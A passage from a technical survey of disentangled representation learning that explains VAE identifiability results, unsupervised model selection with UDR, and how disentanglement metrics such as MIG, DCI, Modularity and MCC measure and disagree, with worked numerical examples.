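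3. Within that budget, the best choice is to give less noise to the codes that affect the image more. The smallest achievable error then depends only on the product of the lengths ‖cⱼ‖.
4. Rotating the codes changes these lengths but not the volume of the box that the vectors span. The product of the lengths equals this volume when the vectors are perpendicular, and exceeds it otherwise.

Training therefore favours codes that change the image in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) does something similar for linear models by finding the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

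Suppose that position and hue change the image in perpendicular directions, that a unit change in position moves the image by 10 and a unit change in hue moves it by 1, and that the budget fixes the product of the two noise variances at 0.0001. The error is smallest when the variances are 0.001 for position and 0.1 for hue, and the noise then adds 100 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.2. After a 45-degree rotation, each code mixes position and hue equally, and a unit change in either code moves the image by a squared distance of 50.5. The best variances are now 0.01 each, and the noise adds 1.01, about five times as much, so training the VAE strongly favors keeping position and hue in separate codes.

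But if both lengths were 1, the rotated codes would also have length 1 and be perpendicular, so the error would be the same. The mechanism therefore doesn't explain the result with the blurred spot.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by allowing the noise on different codes to be correlated, which removes the preference. The disentanglement score of a β-VAE on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. On an artificial data set with two factors and a linear map, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71. These drops are convincing evidence that independent noise matters. But 0.33 is low on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof also holds other parts of the training objective fixed, so it establishes that there is a pressure toward perpendicular codes but doesn't establish that training will reach them.

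Perpendicular codes are also only right for data whose factors act in perpendicular directions. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) assume this explicitly in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They prove that if each factor changes the observation in a direction locally perpendicular to the others, and every combination of factor values is possible, then the factors are identifiable even when they are not independent. They present the result as a challenge to claims that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is compatible with the 2019 theorem because the new assumption is itself an inductive bias.

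### Agreement between runs as a substitute for labels

If successful VAEs all tend toward the same perpendicular codes, they should resemble one another, while unsuccessful ones can be entangled in many ways. Duan, Matthey and colleagues used this idea to choose models without labels in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019). Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), trains several models with the same settings but different seeds, then scores each model by how closely its codes match those of the others.

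To compare two models, UDR measures the similarity R(a, b) between every code a of one and every code b of the other, ignoring signs. It disregards codes that carry almost no information. Each remaining code b then receives

(largest R(a, b))² / (sum of R(a, b) over all a)

and the codes of the first model are scored in the same way. The score for the pair is the average over the informative codes, and a model's final score is the median over its pairs. A code that matches one counterpart perfectly and has no similarity to the others scores 1. If one model's codes are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other's, each code has a similarity of about 0.7 with two counterparts and scores only 0.49/1.4 = 0.35.

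Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models from six methods and three data sets. For two of the data sets, they reused models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. The average rank correlation between UDR and four label-based scores was 0.54, and it rose to 0.60 when they compared each model with models from all settings. The label-based scores correlated only slightly better with one another, at 0.67 on average.

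UDR also had a rank correlation of 0.8 with fairness on a classification task, compared with 0.72 for the label-based scores. Its rank correlation with how quickly a reinforcement learning agent learned a task was 0.56. These results are impressive for a method that uses no labels, but a correlation of 0.6 still leaves plenty of room for choosing the wrong model.

UDR scores models by comparing them with one another, so it cannot detect a single disentangled model among entangled ones, because none of the others resemble it. The comparison also requires training many models for each setting. UDR often ranks models that represent a few factors cleanly above models that represent all of them.

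A more basic problem is that agreement between runs shows only that a method consistently finds the same factors, which may be the wrong ones. A method that always returned brightness and colour for the outdoor photographs, instead of time of day and cloud cover, could get a perfect UDR score.

Duan and colleagues would not count every such case as a failure, because they argue that data can have several equally valid sets of factors. Colour, for instance, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a label-based score unfairly penalises a model that learns a different description from the experimenter's. This is a reasonable objection to the scores, but accepting it changes the goal from finding the true factors to finding one plausible set repeatedly.

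Locatello and colleagues wrote in 2020 that UDR might help to select stable settings, but they still called unsupervised model selection unsolved. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposed another method for ranking VAEs and reported that its rankings correlated well with performance on later tasks. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used UDR outside image models, to help choose the learning rate and level of sparsity for autoencoders trained on a language model's activations.

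### Results from 2025 and 2026

Results still depend on the random seed, though more for some methods than for others. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports DCI scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when each code helps to predict only one factor. β-VAE's score on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds. FactorVAE's score on Shapes3D varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.031.

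Newer methods can beat older ones by more than the usual variation between seeds. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compared its method with seven others over ten seeds. On Shapes3D its average DCI score was 0.84, against 0.61 for both FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with standard deviations of about 0.1. On MPI3D, the robot-arm data, it scored 0.46, against 0.24 for both older methods. However, FactorVAE did slightly better on one of the two scores for Cars3D. Still, these results count against concluding from the 2019 study that the choice of method hardly matters. The six methods in that study were all variants of the VAE, which may explain why they performed alike.

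Model selection has changed less. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls model selection a significant open problem and tunes its settings on ground-truth scores, which it calls "oracle validation". This is a fair way to compare the best results methods can achieve, but it does not show what someone without labels would get. *L-VAE* (2025) also chooses the settings that score highest on a label-based metric, and warns that the choice of metric strongly biases the outcome.

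*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) chooses among its ten seeds without using labels. For each family of models, it reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error, and it acknowledges that this gives the best-case result, not the expected one. Locatello and colleagues had found that reconstruction error, among other quantities, was an unreliable guide to disentanglement.

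## Which assumptions or labels make recovery possible?

Theorem 1 concerns a method that uses only unlabelled observations, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and assumes nothing about how the factors produce them. Researchers have recovered factors by dropping each of these conditions in turn.

| What the researcher adds | Condition it drops | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|
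| Labels for a few observations | The method never sees a factor's value | No general theorem, though labels can fix even order and scale |
| Pairs of observations that share some factors | Observations are independent of one another | Order, and an invertible transformation of each factor |
| A linear map from factors to data, with non-normal factors | The map can be anything | Order, scale and sign |
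| A time index or other variable that shifts the factors' distribution | The factors have one fixed distribution | Usually order and a transformation of each factor, sometimes a linear mix |

### A few labels

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply once a method observes some values of z, because those labels can rule out mixtures such as the rotated position and hue.

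"Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels" reports results from over 52,000 models trained on four data sets, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred labels cover 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. One group of VAEs was trained without labels, and the labels were used only to pick the best model. For the other group, the training objective had an extra term that pushed the first code towards the labelled value of the first factor, the second code towards the second factor, and so on. With 100 exact labels, the second approach beat the first in 70.5% of trials, each with a randomly chosen data set and disentanglement score.

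Rough labels worked nearly as well as exact ones. The second approach still won 64.8% of trials when the labels sorted each factor into at most five bins, and 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. It won only 50.0%, and so had no advantage, when the labels covered only two of the factors. This suggests that someone with an hour for labelling should label every factor coarsely rather than a few factors precisely.

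These results are empirical. Infinitely many functions fit the 100 labels but differ on all the other images, so the method still relies on the VAE's biases to extend the labels to the rest of the data. The unlabelled images matter too, since networks trained on the labels alone did worse on SmallNORB, a data set of toy photographs. Someone also has to know what the factors are and be able to identify their values in an observation, which Locatello and colleagues acknowledge isn't always possible.

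### Pairs that share factors

A weaker kind of supervision is knowing that two images have something in common. Two video frames taken a moment apart might show a robot arm with one joint moved and everything else unchanged. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of when such information guarantees disentanglement, but its methods for pairs need annotations saying which factors changed or stayed the same. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that knowing how many factors changed is enough.

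In their model, a program draws factors z and produces the first image. It then redraws k factors chosen at random, keeps the rest, and produces the second image. If k = 1 and the factors are position and hue, one true factor stays the same in every pair. But moving the shape at constant hue changes both rotated factors, so a method that requires one unchanged code per pair can rule out the rotation.

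With more factors, a single pair only separates the shared factors from the changed ones. The proof combines pairs to isolate each factor. For example, if one pair shares position and hue, and another shares hue and size, hue is the only factor shared in both. The theorem therefore requires that, for every factor, two randomly chosen shared sets have some chance of overlapping in that factor alone. If position and hue always change together or stay fixed together, no number of pairs will separate them. The theorem also assumes continuous factors, a smooth invertible map from factors to images, unlimited data and a known, fixed k. Under these conditions, the factors can be recovered up to order and an invertible transformation of each one.

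The practical method, Ada-GVAE, estimates which factors a pair of images shares. It compares the encoder's outputs code by code and treats the codes that differ least as shared. It then replaces each shared code with its average over the two images, so the decoder has to use the same value of that code to rebuild both. The table gives median DCI scores for experiments in which the number of changed factors varied from pair to pair.

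| Data set | Best unsupervised method | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Locatello and colleagues used reconstruction error, without labels, to select among models trained on image pairs. Reconstruction error correlated with disentanglement in these models, although it had been a poor guide for ordinary VAEs. This is probably because a model can reconstruct both images well only if the codes it shares between them represent what the images have in common.

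The gains were large on four of the five data sets, but a program made the pairs from the true factors, so the assumption about sharing was true by construction. As more factors changed in each pair, the results fell toward those of an ordinary β-VAE. An older method, GVAE, takes as input which factors changed, and its scores fell noticeably when the researchers told it that only one factor had changed in pairs where others had changed too.

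### Linear maps

Linear ICA needs no labels or pairs. It can recover independent, non-normal sources z from x = Mz, up to order and scale. The standard reference for this guarantee is Pierre Comon's 1994 paper.

Take two independent sources with mean 0 and variance 1. Fixing the variances costs nothing, because we can double a source and halve the matching column of M without changing x. (For the same reason, no method can recover a source's scale.) M has four entries. The covariance matrix of x is MMᵀ, which contains only three separate numbers: two variances and one covariance. The missing number is an angle. If we rescale and combine the observations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, a step called whitening, we get, apart from a possible reflection,

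y₁ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ

y₂ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

with θ unknown. To find it we need something other than variances and covariances. One option is the excess kurtosis κ(y) = E[y⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a standard normal variable and −1.2 for a uniform one with variance 1. For independent sources,

κ(y₁) = κ(z₁) cos⁴θ + κ(z₂) sin⁴θ

If both sources are uniform, this equals −1.2 at θ = 0, rises to −0.6 at 45 degrees, and returns to −1.2 at 90 degrees. We can therefore try every rotation of the whitened data and keep one where the kurtosis is furthest from zero. At that angle, y₁ is one of the sources and y₂ is the other. We can't tell which is which, or whether a sign has flipped, because the kurtosis is the same at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

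If both sources are normal, the kurtosis is zero at every angle. No other statistic can identify the correct rotation either, because rotating these sources leaves their distribution unchanged.

### Distributions that change

Pixels don't depend linearly on position and hue, so images need a nonlinear method. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) allows any smooth invertible map from sources to data, provided the sources' distributions change over time. The method cuts a time series into segments and trains a network to predict which segment each data point came from. The network's last hidden layer is the representation.

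This works because the map stays the same while the sources change. The log-density of an observation x in segment t is

log pₜ(x) = log pₜ(s₁) + log pₜ(s₂) + J(x)

where s₁ and s₂ are the sources behind x, and J(x) corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes volumes near x. J may be very complicated, but it is the same in every segment, so it cancels when we subtract one segment's log-density from another's. An ideal classifier learns exactly these differences.

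Suppose both sources are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in the first segment. In the second segment the variance of s₁ is 4, and in the third the variance of s₂ is 4 instead. Then

log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = 0.375 s₁² − ln 2

log p₃(x) − log p₁(x) = 0.375 s₂² − ln 2

Each difference here depends on only one source, however nonlinear the map is. In general, the differences are weighted sums of s₁² and s₂². Linear ICA can unmix these sums because squares are never negative and so can't be normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that for such sources the signs can be recovered too, which leaves only the order of the sources and an increasing or decreasing transformation of each one undetermined. But the variances have to change separately. If both had risen to 4 together, the difference would depend on s₁² + s₂², which stays the same when the sources are rotated.

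*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to VAEs. Any observed variable u, such as a class label or the previous data point, can replace the segment number as long as the factors are independent once u is known. Temperature and hours of daylight, for instance, are correlated over a year but might be roughly independent within a month. The theorem guarantees recovery of a transformed version of each factor, up to an invertible linear mix, and in many cases the mix is only a reordering. The main exception is when u shifts only the factors' means. If the factors are normal with fixed variance 1, a rotated version also has independent normal factors with shifting means, so the data can't distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones.

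The theorem's guarantee may not hold for a trained VAE, because no actual training run meets all of its conditions. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists four: infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder family that contains the exact distribution of the factors given the data, and training that finds the global optimum.

### The same answer every time, or the right one

Restricting the nonlinear maps also helps. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, consider maps that nearly preserve distances. Suppose two decoders can produce the same images and both preserve distances exactly. Turning one model's codes into images, and those images into the other model's codes, then also preserves distances, so the two sets of codes can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. This rules out the nonlinear mixtures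 of Theorem 1, which stretch some distances more than others. Linear ICA can then remove the rotation if the codes are suitably non-normal.

The argument compares two trained models and doesn't involve the true factors. Nelson and colleagues therefore separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A model is *statistically identifiable* if every run that minimises the training objective gives the same representation, up to a stated simple transformation and perhaps a small error. It is *structurally identifiable* if the representation also matches the factors that generated the data. The first property holds if training fixes the network's output and the decoder nearly preserves distances. The second requires assumptions about the world, namely that the true factors are independent and non-normal and that the true map from factors to data nearly preserves distances. The model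 must also reconstruct the data perfectly.

Researchers can measure the first property on any model by training it twice. For two runs of the language model Pythia-160M, ICA removed 25% of the disagreement that the best possible rigid alignment would have removed. For masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, it removed 59%. They can measure the second property only where the factors are known. On four such data sets, an ordinary autoencoder followed by ICA had an average modularity of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.39 for the same autoencoder without ICA. That is impressive for such a simple method, but β-TCVAE did better on MPI3D, and the researchers used labels to choose the settings.

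The assumption about distances is plausible for some images. When a white square on a black background moves slightly to the right, a thin strip of pixels turns white at its right edge and another turns black at its left edge. These strips are the same size wherever the square starts. But a bigger square has longer edges, so the same movement changes more pixels. If size varies as well as position, the map preserves distances only approximately.

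### Whether the data can confirm the assumption

All these guarantees can fail if their assumptions are false, and a perfect fit to the observations doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Suppose the data come from the second program in the argument for Theorem 1, which draws ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ and computes position and hue from them nonlinearly. Two sensors then record linear mixtures of position and hue. Linear ICA will return position and hue, which are independent and uniform and fit the linear model perfectly. But they are entangled versions of the true factors, ẑ₁ and ẑ₂, and no further recordings would reveal the error.

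Some assumptions can't be tested because they are about the hidden factors themselves. Nelson and colleagues give an example from contrastive learning, which trains networks to assign similar codes to altered copies of the same image. One well-known guarantee requires the alterations to vary the true factors in a particular even way, which nobody can check without access to those factors.

Pairs of observations raise a similar difficulty. If a robot has two motors that each move both joints, running only one motor between two frames changes both joint angles but only one motor setting. A method that looks for unchanged codes would return the motor settings, and a researcher who wanted joint angles could not tell from the fit that anything was wrong.

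The motor settings are arguably perfectly good factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this argument seems right. An electrical circuit has an ambient temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current determine the voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A representation with all four and one with just temperature and current both describe the circuit correctly. Which one is appropriate depends on what the researcher wants to do with it, so it can't be determined from the representation alone.

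## What does each disentanglement metric measure?

Nearly all disentanglement metrics compare a model's codes with the factors that generated the data, so researchers can use them only when they know those factors. UDR is an exception because it compares trained models with one another. Some of the metrics that use known factors measure modularity, which is high when each code captures only one factor. Others measure compactness, also called completeness, which is high when each factor is captured by only one code.

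Locatello and colleagues sort the metrics into two families. For metrics based on intervention, a researcher fixes or changes a factor and measures how the codes change. For metrics based on observation, the researcher takes a labelled sample without controlling the factors, estimates a table of how strongly each code relates to each factor, and reduces the table to one number. Intervention is harder because it requires either the program that generated the images or a collection of images with the combinations of factors the procedure needs. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) leaves out the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores for this reason.

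### Fixing a factor and watching the codes

The BetaVAE score comes from the inventors of the β-VAE. In Locatello and colleagues' version, the procedure is:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as position.
2. Draw 64 pairs of images. The two images in a pair have the same position, and all the other factors vary freely.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two images in each code, and average it over the 64 pairs. This gives a list with one number per code.
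4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and train a linear classifier to predict from each list which factor the pairs shared.

The score is the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new lists. If one code holds position and nothing else, its average difference is zero whenever the pairs share a position, so the classifier's task is easy. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* used an earlier version of this score, in which one factor changed and the rest stayed the same. It explains that the classifier must be simple because a powerful one could do the disentangling itself.

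The linear classifier in the BetaVAE score can succeed even when codes are entangled. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) tested a representation of eight factors in which every code was an equal mix of two factors and every factor appeared in two codes. The BetaVAE score was still perfect. Fixing a factor shrinks the differences in the two codes that contain it, and no other factor appears in both, so the classifier can identify which factor was fixed.

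*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) introduced the FactorVAE score, which gives the classifier less information. The researcher fixes one factor at the same value for a whole batch of images, divides each code by its standard deviation over the full data set, and notes which code varies least within the batch. The researcher first drops codes that carry no information, so that they aren't picked as the least varying. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) writes the results as a table of votes, in which Vᵢⱼ counts how often code i varied least when factor j was fixed. For a new batch, the classifier receives only the code that varied least and predicts the factor with the most votes for that code. The score is again the accuracy. Random guessing among d factors achieves 1/d on either score, so 0.5 is no better than chance when there are only two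 factors.

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, found entangled codes that get a perfect FactorVAE score. With three independent standard normal factors, their codes are

c₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.5z₃

c₂ = 0.4z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.5z₃

c₃ = 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.6z₃

Fixing z₁ leaves 62% of the variance of c₁ and about 76% of the variance of the other two codes, so c₁ varies least. Likewise, c₂ varies least when z₂ is fixed, and c₃ when z₃ is fixed. The score depends on which code responds most to each factor, not on whether that code also responds to other factors.

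Sepliarskaia and colleagues class both scores as attempts to measure whether each code captures only one factor. The scores don't fall if several codes copy the same factor, but they do fall if the codes omit two or more factors, because the classifier then can't tell which of the missing factors the researcher fixed.

The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) measures how much a code changes when its target factor is fixed and other factors vary. The researcher fixes the target and computes the code's average, then also fixes another factor and records how far the average shifts. The researcher averages the largest such shift over the values of the target, then divides by the largest shift possible when the target is free. The score is 1 minus this ratio. Each code keeps its highest score across targets, so IRS rewards codes that each depend on a single factor.

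For example, let position p and hue h be independent, each taking the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and let a code equal 4p + h. At any given position, changing the hue moves the code at most 1.5 from its average for that position. When position also varies, the code can be up to 7.5 from its overall average. The IRS is 1 − 1.5/7.5 = 0.8. The score is high because hue moves the code only a little, even though the code determines both position and hue exactly.

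### Summarising a table of codes and factors

The observational metrics start from a table with one row per code and one column per factor. Some compare the entries within a column to check whether a single code captures the factor, while others compare the entries within a row to check whether a code captures more than one factor. The metrics also differ in how they fill in the table. Some use mutual information, and others train a model to predict the factors from the codes.

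Mutual information is defined through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to determine its value. The mutual information between a code c and a factor z is

I(c; z) = H(z) − H(z|c)

The first term is the factor's entropy, and the second is the entropy that remains once the code is known. The difference is zero if the code and the factor are independent, and equals H(z) if the code determines the factor.

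**Mutual Information Gap (MIG).** *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced this metric. For each factor zₖ, let c₍₁₎ be the code with the most information about it and c₍₂₎ the code with the second most. With d factors,

MIG = (1/d) Σₖ [I(c₍₁₎; zₖ) − I(c₍₂₎; zₖ)] / H(zₖ)

MIG rewards one code per factor. A factor that no code captures contributes zero, so omissions lower the score.

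**SAP (Separated Attribute Predictability).** SAP also averages the gap between the best two codes for each factor, but it scores each code by how well it predicts the factor. For a continuous factor, the score is the share of the factor's variance that a linear regression on that one code explains. For a discrete factor, it is a classifier's accuracy. SAP rewards one code per factor, provided the relationship is close to linear. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give the example of two factors, z₁ and z₂, uniform between −1 and 1, with codes z₁¹⁵ and z₂¹⁵. Each code determines its factor exactly, but the regression explains only 32% of the variance, so SAP is 0.32.

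**Modularity.** This metric uses mutual information again, but compares factors within each code. If z* is the factor about which code cᵢ has the most information, the code's score is

1 − Σ I(cᵢ; zₖ)² / [(d − 1) I(cᵢ; z*)²]

where the sum runs over all the other factors. The average over codes is the Modularity score, which rewards one factor per code. The division by d − 1 makes it lenient when there are many factors. A code that is equally informative about two of the five factors in dSprites, and uninformative about the other three, scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

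**DCI disentanglement and completeness.** Here the researcher trains a model, such as a random forest or a lasso regression (a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights to zero), to predict each factor from all the codes together. The table contains Rᵢⱼ, the importance of code i for predicting factor j. Dividing each row by its total gives shares pᵢⱼ, and dividing each column by its total gives shares qᵢⱼ. With m codes,

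disentanglement of code i = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ / log d

completeness of factor j = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ / log m

Each formula gives 1 if all the importance is in one place, and 0 if it is spread evenly. The overall disentanglement score weights each code by its share of the total importance, so codes that predict nothing hardly count. The overall completeness score averages over factors. Disentanglement rewards one factor per code, and completeness rewards one code per factor. (DCI's third score, informativeness, measures how accurately the codes predict the factors.)

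The code that is equally informative about two of five factors scores 0.75 on Modularity. If its importance is also split equally between those two factors, it scores 0.57 on DCI disentanglement. The two metrics measure the same property on different scales. DCI disentanglement also depends on how a code's importance is spread over the factors other than its main one. In an example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, each of 11 codes has 80% of its importance on one factor and 2% on each of the other ten, and the score is 0.6. If the remaining 20% were all on one other factor, the score would be 0.79.

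Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement can be perfect even when factors are missing from the codes, because a missing factor adds no importance to the table. A representation that contains only position scores 1, although measuring informativeness would reveal the missing factors.

### Two cases worked by hand

In the earlier example, position p and hue h each have four equally likely values and therefore 2 bits of entropy. Suppose a representation has two codes, c₁ = 4p + h and c₂ = 0. Each combination of position and hue gives a different value of c₁, so c₁ has 2 bits of information about each factor, and c₂ has none.

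| Metric | Calculation for the combined code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | (2 − 0)/2 for each factor | 1 |
| DCI completeness | Each factor has all its importance on c₁ | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | The importance of c₁ is split ½ and ½ | 0 |
| Modularity of c₁ | 1 − 2²/(1 × 2²) | 0 |

For the empty code c₂, the Modularity formula gives 0/0. The average is 0 if the code is left out and 0.5 if it is scored as 1. Carbonneau and colleagues criticise Modularity because it has no rule for discarding empty codes.

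Now suppose that a representation has four codes, (p, p, h, h), so that each factor has two identical copies.

| Metric | Calculation for the copied codes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | (2 − 2)/2 for each factor | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 − log 2/log 4 for each factor | 0.5 |
| DCI disentanglement | Each code has all its importance on one factor | 1 |
| Modularity | 1 − 0²/(1 × 2²) for each code | 1 |

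MIG and DCI completeness rank the combined code above the copies, while DCI disentanglement and Modularity rank the copies above the combined code.

These calculations are idealised in three ways. First, they use exact mutual information, whereas researchers estimate it by sorting each code's values into bins (Locatello and colleagues use 20). If a researcher sorted the 16 values of c₁ into four equal bins, each bin would contain one position and all four hues, and the information about hue would disappear. Second, the calculations assume that the prediction model can predict hue from c₁, which a linear model does badly. Third, they assume that the model divides importance equally between copies. Carbonneau and colleagues tested this last assumption with four factors copied into eight codes, for which the formula gives a completeness of 0.67. A random forest gave 0.7, but a lasso gave 1.0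 because it used one copy of each factor and gave the other no weight.

MIG and Modularity contradict each other because MIG compares codes for a fixed factor, while Modularity compares factors for a fixed code. They would still disagree if every estimate were perfect. Both representations are noise-free, the calculations assume unlimited data, and no training is involved, but none of these idealisations causes the contradiction.

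SAP differs from MIG in the first case, even though both use a gap between codes. A linear regression on c₁ explains 16/17 of the variance in position but only 1/17 of the variance in hue, which gives a SAP of 0.5. The two shares cannot add up to more than 1, because position and hue are uncorrelated. For the copies, SAP and MIG are both 0.

The intervention-based scores also differ on the combined code. Pairs of images with the same position differ in c₁ by 1.25 on average, while pairs with the same hue differ by 5. The BetaVAE classifier can tell the two kinds of pair apart almost every time, so its score is close to 1. The FactorVAE score drops the empty code, which leaves only c₁. Since c₁ then always varies least, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy is 0.5. Both scores are 1 for the copies.

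These cases require spare codes, since copying a factor takes up extra codes and combining factors leaves codes empty. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that if there are as many codes as factors and every factor is represented, one factor per code implies one code per factor. Models often have spare codes; Locatello and colleagues, for example, gave every VAE ten codes. The first case occurs in trained models. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that a strong penalty can gather all the factors into one code and make MIG large, and it excludes such models from its comparisons.

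### One score or several

Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, propose a correction to MIG called JEMMIG. For each factor it is

H(c₍₁₎, z) − I(c₍₁₎; z) + I(c₍₂₎; z)

where H(c₍₁₎, z) is the joint entropy of the factor and its best code. Lower is better, and a code that contains one factor and nothing else scores 0 if no other code contains that factor. In the example, the combined code gets 4 − 2 + 0 = 2 bits for each factor, because it has 4 bits of entropy. The copies get 2 − 2 + 2 = 2 bits. JEMMIG detects both problems, but the number doesn't show which one a representation has.

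This supports Carbonneau and colleagues' advice to measure the properties separately. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* measures them separately by reporting both MIG and DCI disentanglement, which detects when one latent dimension encodes several factors, a problem MIG misses.

Carbonneau and colleagues also argue that one factor per code matters more in practice than one code per factor. A single code for an angle has to jump from 360 degrees back to 0, while a pair of codes for its sine and cosine changes smoothly. MIG gives such a pair a score of 0, although it would be better for many applications. The argument is good when a factor is naturally circular or has several parts, but weaker when two codes are just copies of each other, because someone adjusting one code to change an image's hue would have to find and change the other as well.

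### Metrics used in identifiability research

Papers on identifiability usually report other metrics. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning, which looks for factors that are also causes. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) appeared in 25 of them, R² in nine, DCI in two and MIG in none.

MCC matches each factor with a different code and averages the strength of the correlations:

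MCC = (1/d) max Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, c₍π(i)₎)|

Here π(i) is the code matched with factor i, and the maximum is over all one-to-one matchings. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, MCC measures recovery up to reordering and rescaling, including sign changes. With Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks of the values, it also allows a separate increasing or decreasing transformation of each factor. If the code for a standard normal factor z is z³, the Pearson correlation is 0.77 and the Spearman correlation is 1.

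R² is the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the codes explains, averaged over factors. The regression is usually linear, in which case R² measures how well the codes recover the factors up to an invertible linear mix, possibly with a shift. R² is 1 for the original factors and for any such mix of them, so it cannot show whether the codes are disentangled.

Suppose position and hue are independent with equal variance, and a method returns them rotated by 45 degrees. Each code's correlation with each factor is about 0.71 in absolute value, so MCC is about 0.71, while R² is 1. If a theorem guarantees recovery only up to a linear mix, the R² of 1 confirms that the method achieved this, and the lower MCC isn't evidence of failure. But R² can't support a claim that the method found position and hue separately, because it is 1 here even though each code mixes the two.

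In this example, codes that mix the two factors equally still have an MCC of 0.71. When there are more codes than factors, the MCC can be perfect even if some codes mix factors. The codes (p, h, p + h) have an MCC of 1, because the matching pairs the first two codes with position and hue and leaves the third out of the average.

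## How far do the metrics disagree, and why?

MIG and Modularity disagree completely on the combined code and the copied codes, but those codes are artificial. On trained VAEs, most metrics agree to some extent. Locatello and colleagues ranked their models by each metric and computed the rank correlation between each pair of rankings (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones). On dSprites and two of its variants (one with coloured shapes, one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds), all the metrics correlated strongly except Modularity and, in part, IRS. On the other data sets, the correlations were mild. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially well with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

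The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, because MIG is high when each factor has one code, while DCI disentanglement is high when each code has one factor. Both are high if codes and factors match one to one, and both are low if codes mix factors and factors spread over codes. The metrics differ only when a representation meets one condition but not the other, as the combined code and the copies do. The trained models probably include few such representations, and Locatello and colleagues point out that their models don't cover all the possible patterns evenly.

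Chance in the scoring explains little of the disagreement. When Locatello and colleagues computed the scores twice with 10,000 labelled examples, the models ranked in nearly the same order both times. With 100 examples the rankings were much less stable, though those from the FactorVAE score and IRS were more stable than the rest.

### Two models that look alike

Metrics that correlate strongly across thousands of models can still disagree greatly about particular ones. Locatello and colleagues compared two models trained on Shapes3D by changing one code at a time and looking at the resulting images.

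| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I models look about equally disentangled. If anything, the DIP-VAE-I model looks better, because one code of the FactorVAE model slightly changes the object's shape along with another property. Yet the FactorVAE model scores twice as high on MIG and lower on DCI disentanglement.

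A likely reason is that DIP-VAE-I penalises variances other than 1, which keeps the model from leaving codes empty. Shapes3D has six factors and the model has ten codes, so some factors probably occupy several codes, which lowers MIG but not DCI disentanglement. A researcher who used MIG to compare the two training methods would then be penalising DIP-VAE-I for having four more codes than the dataset has factors.

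### The formula and the table

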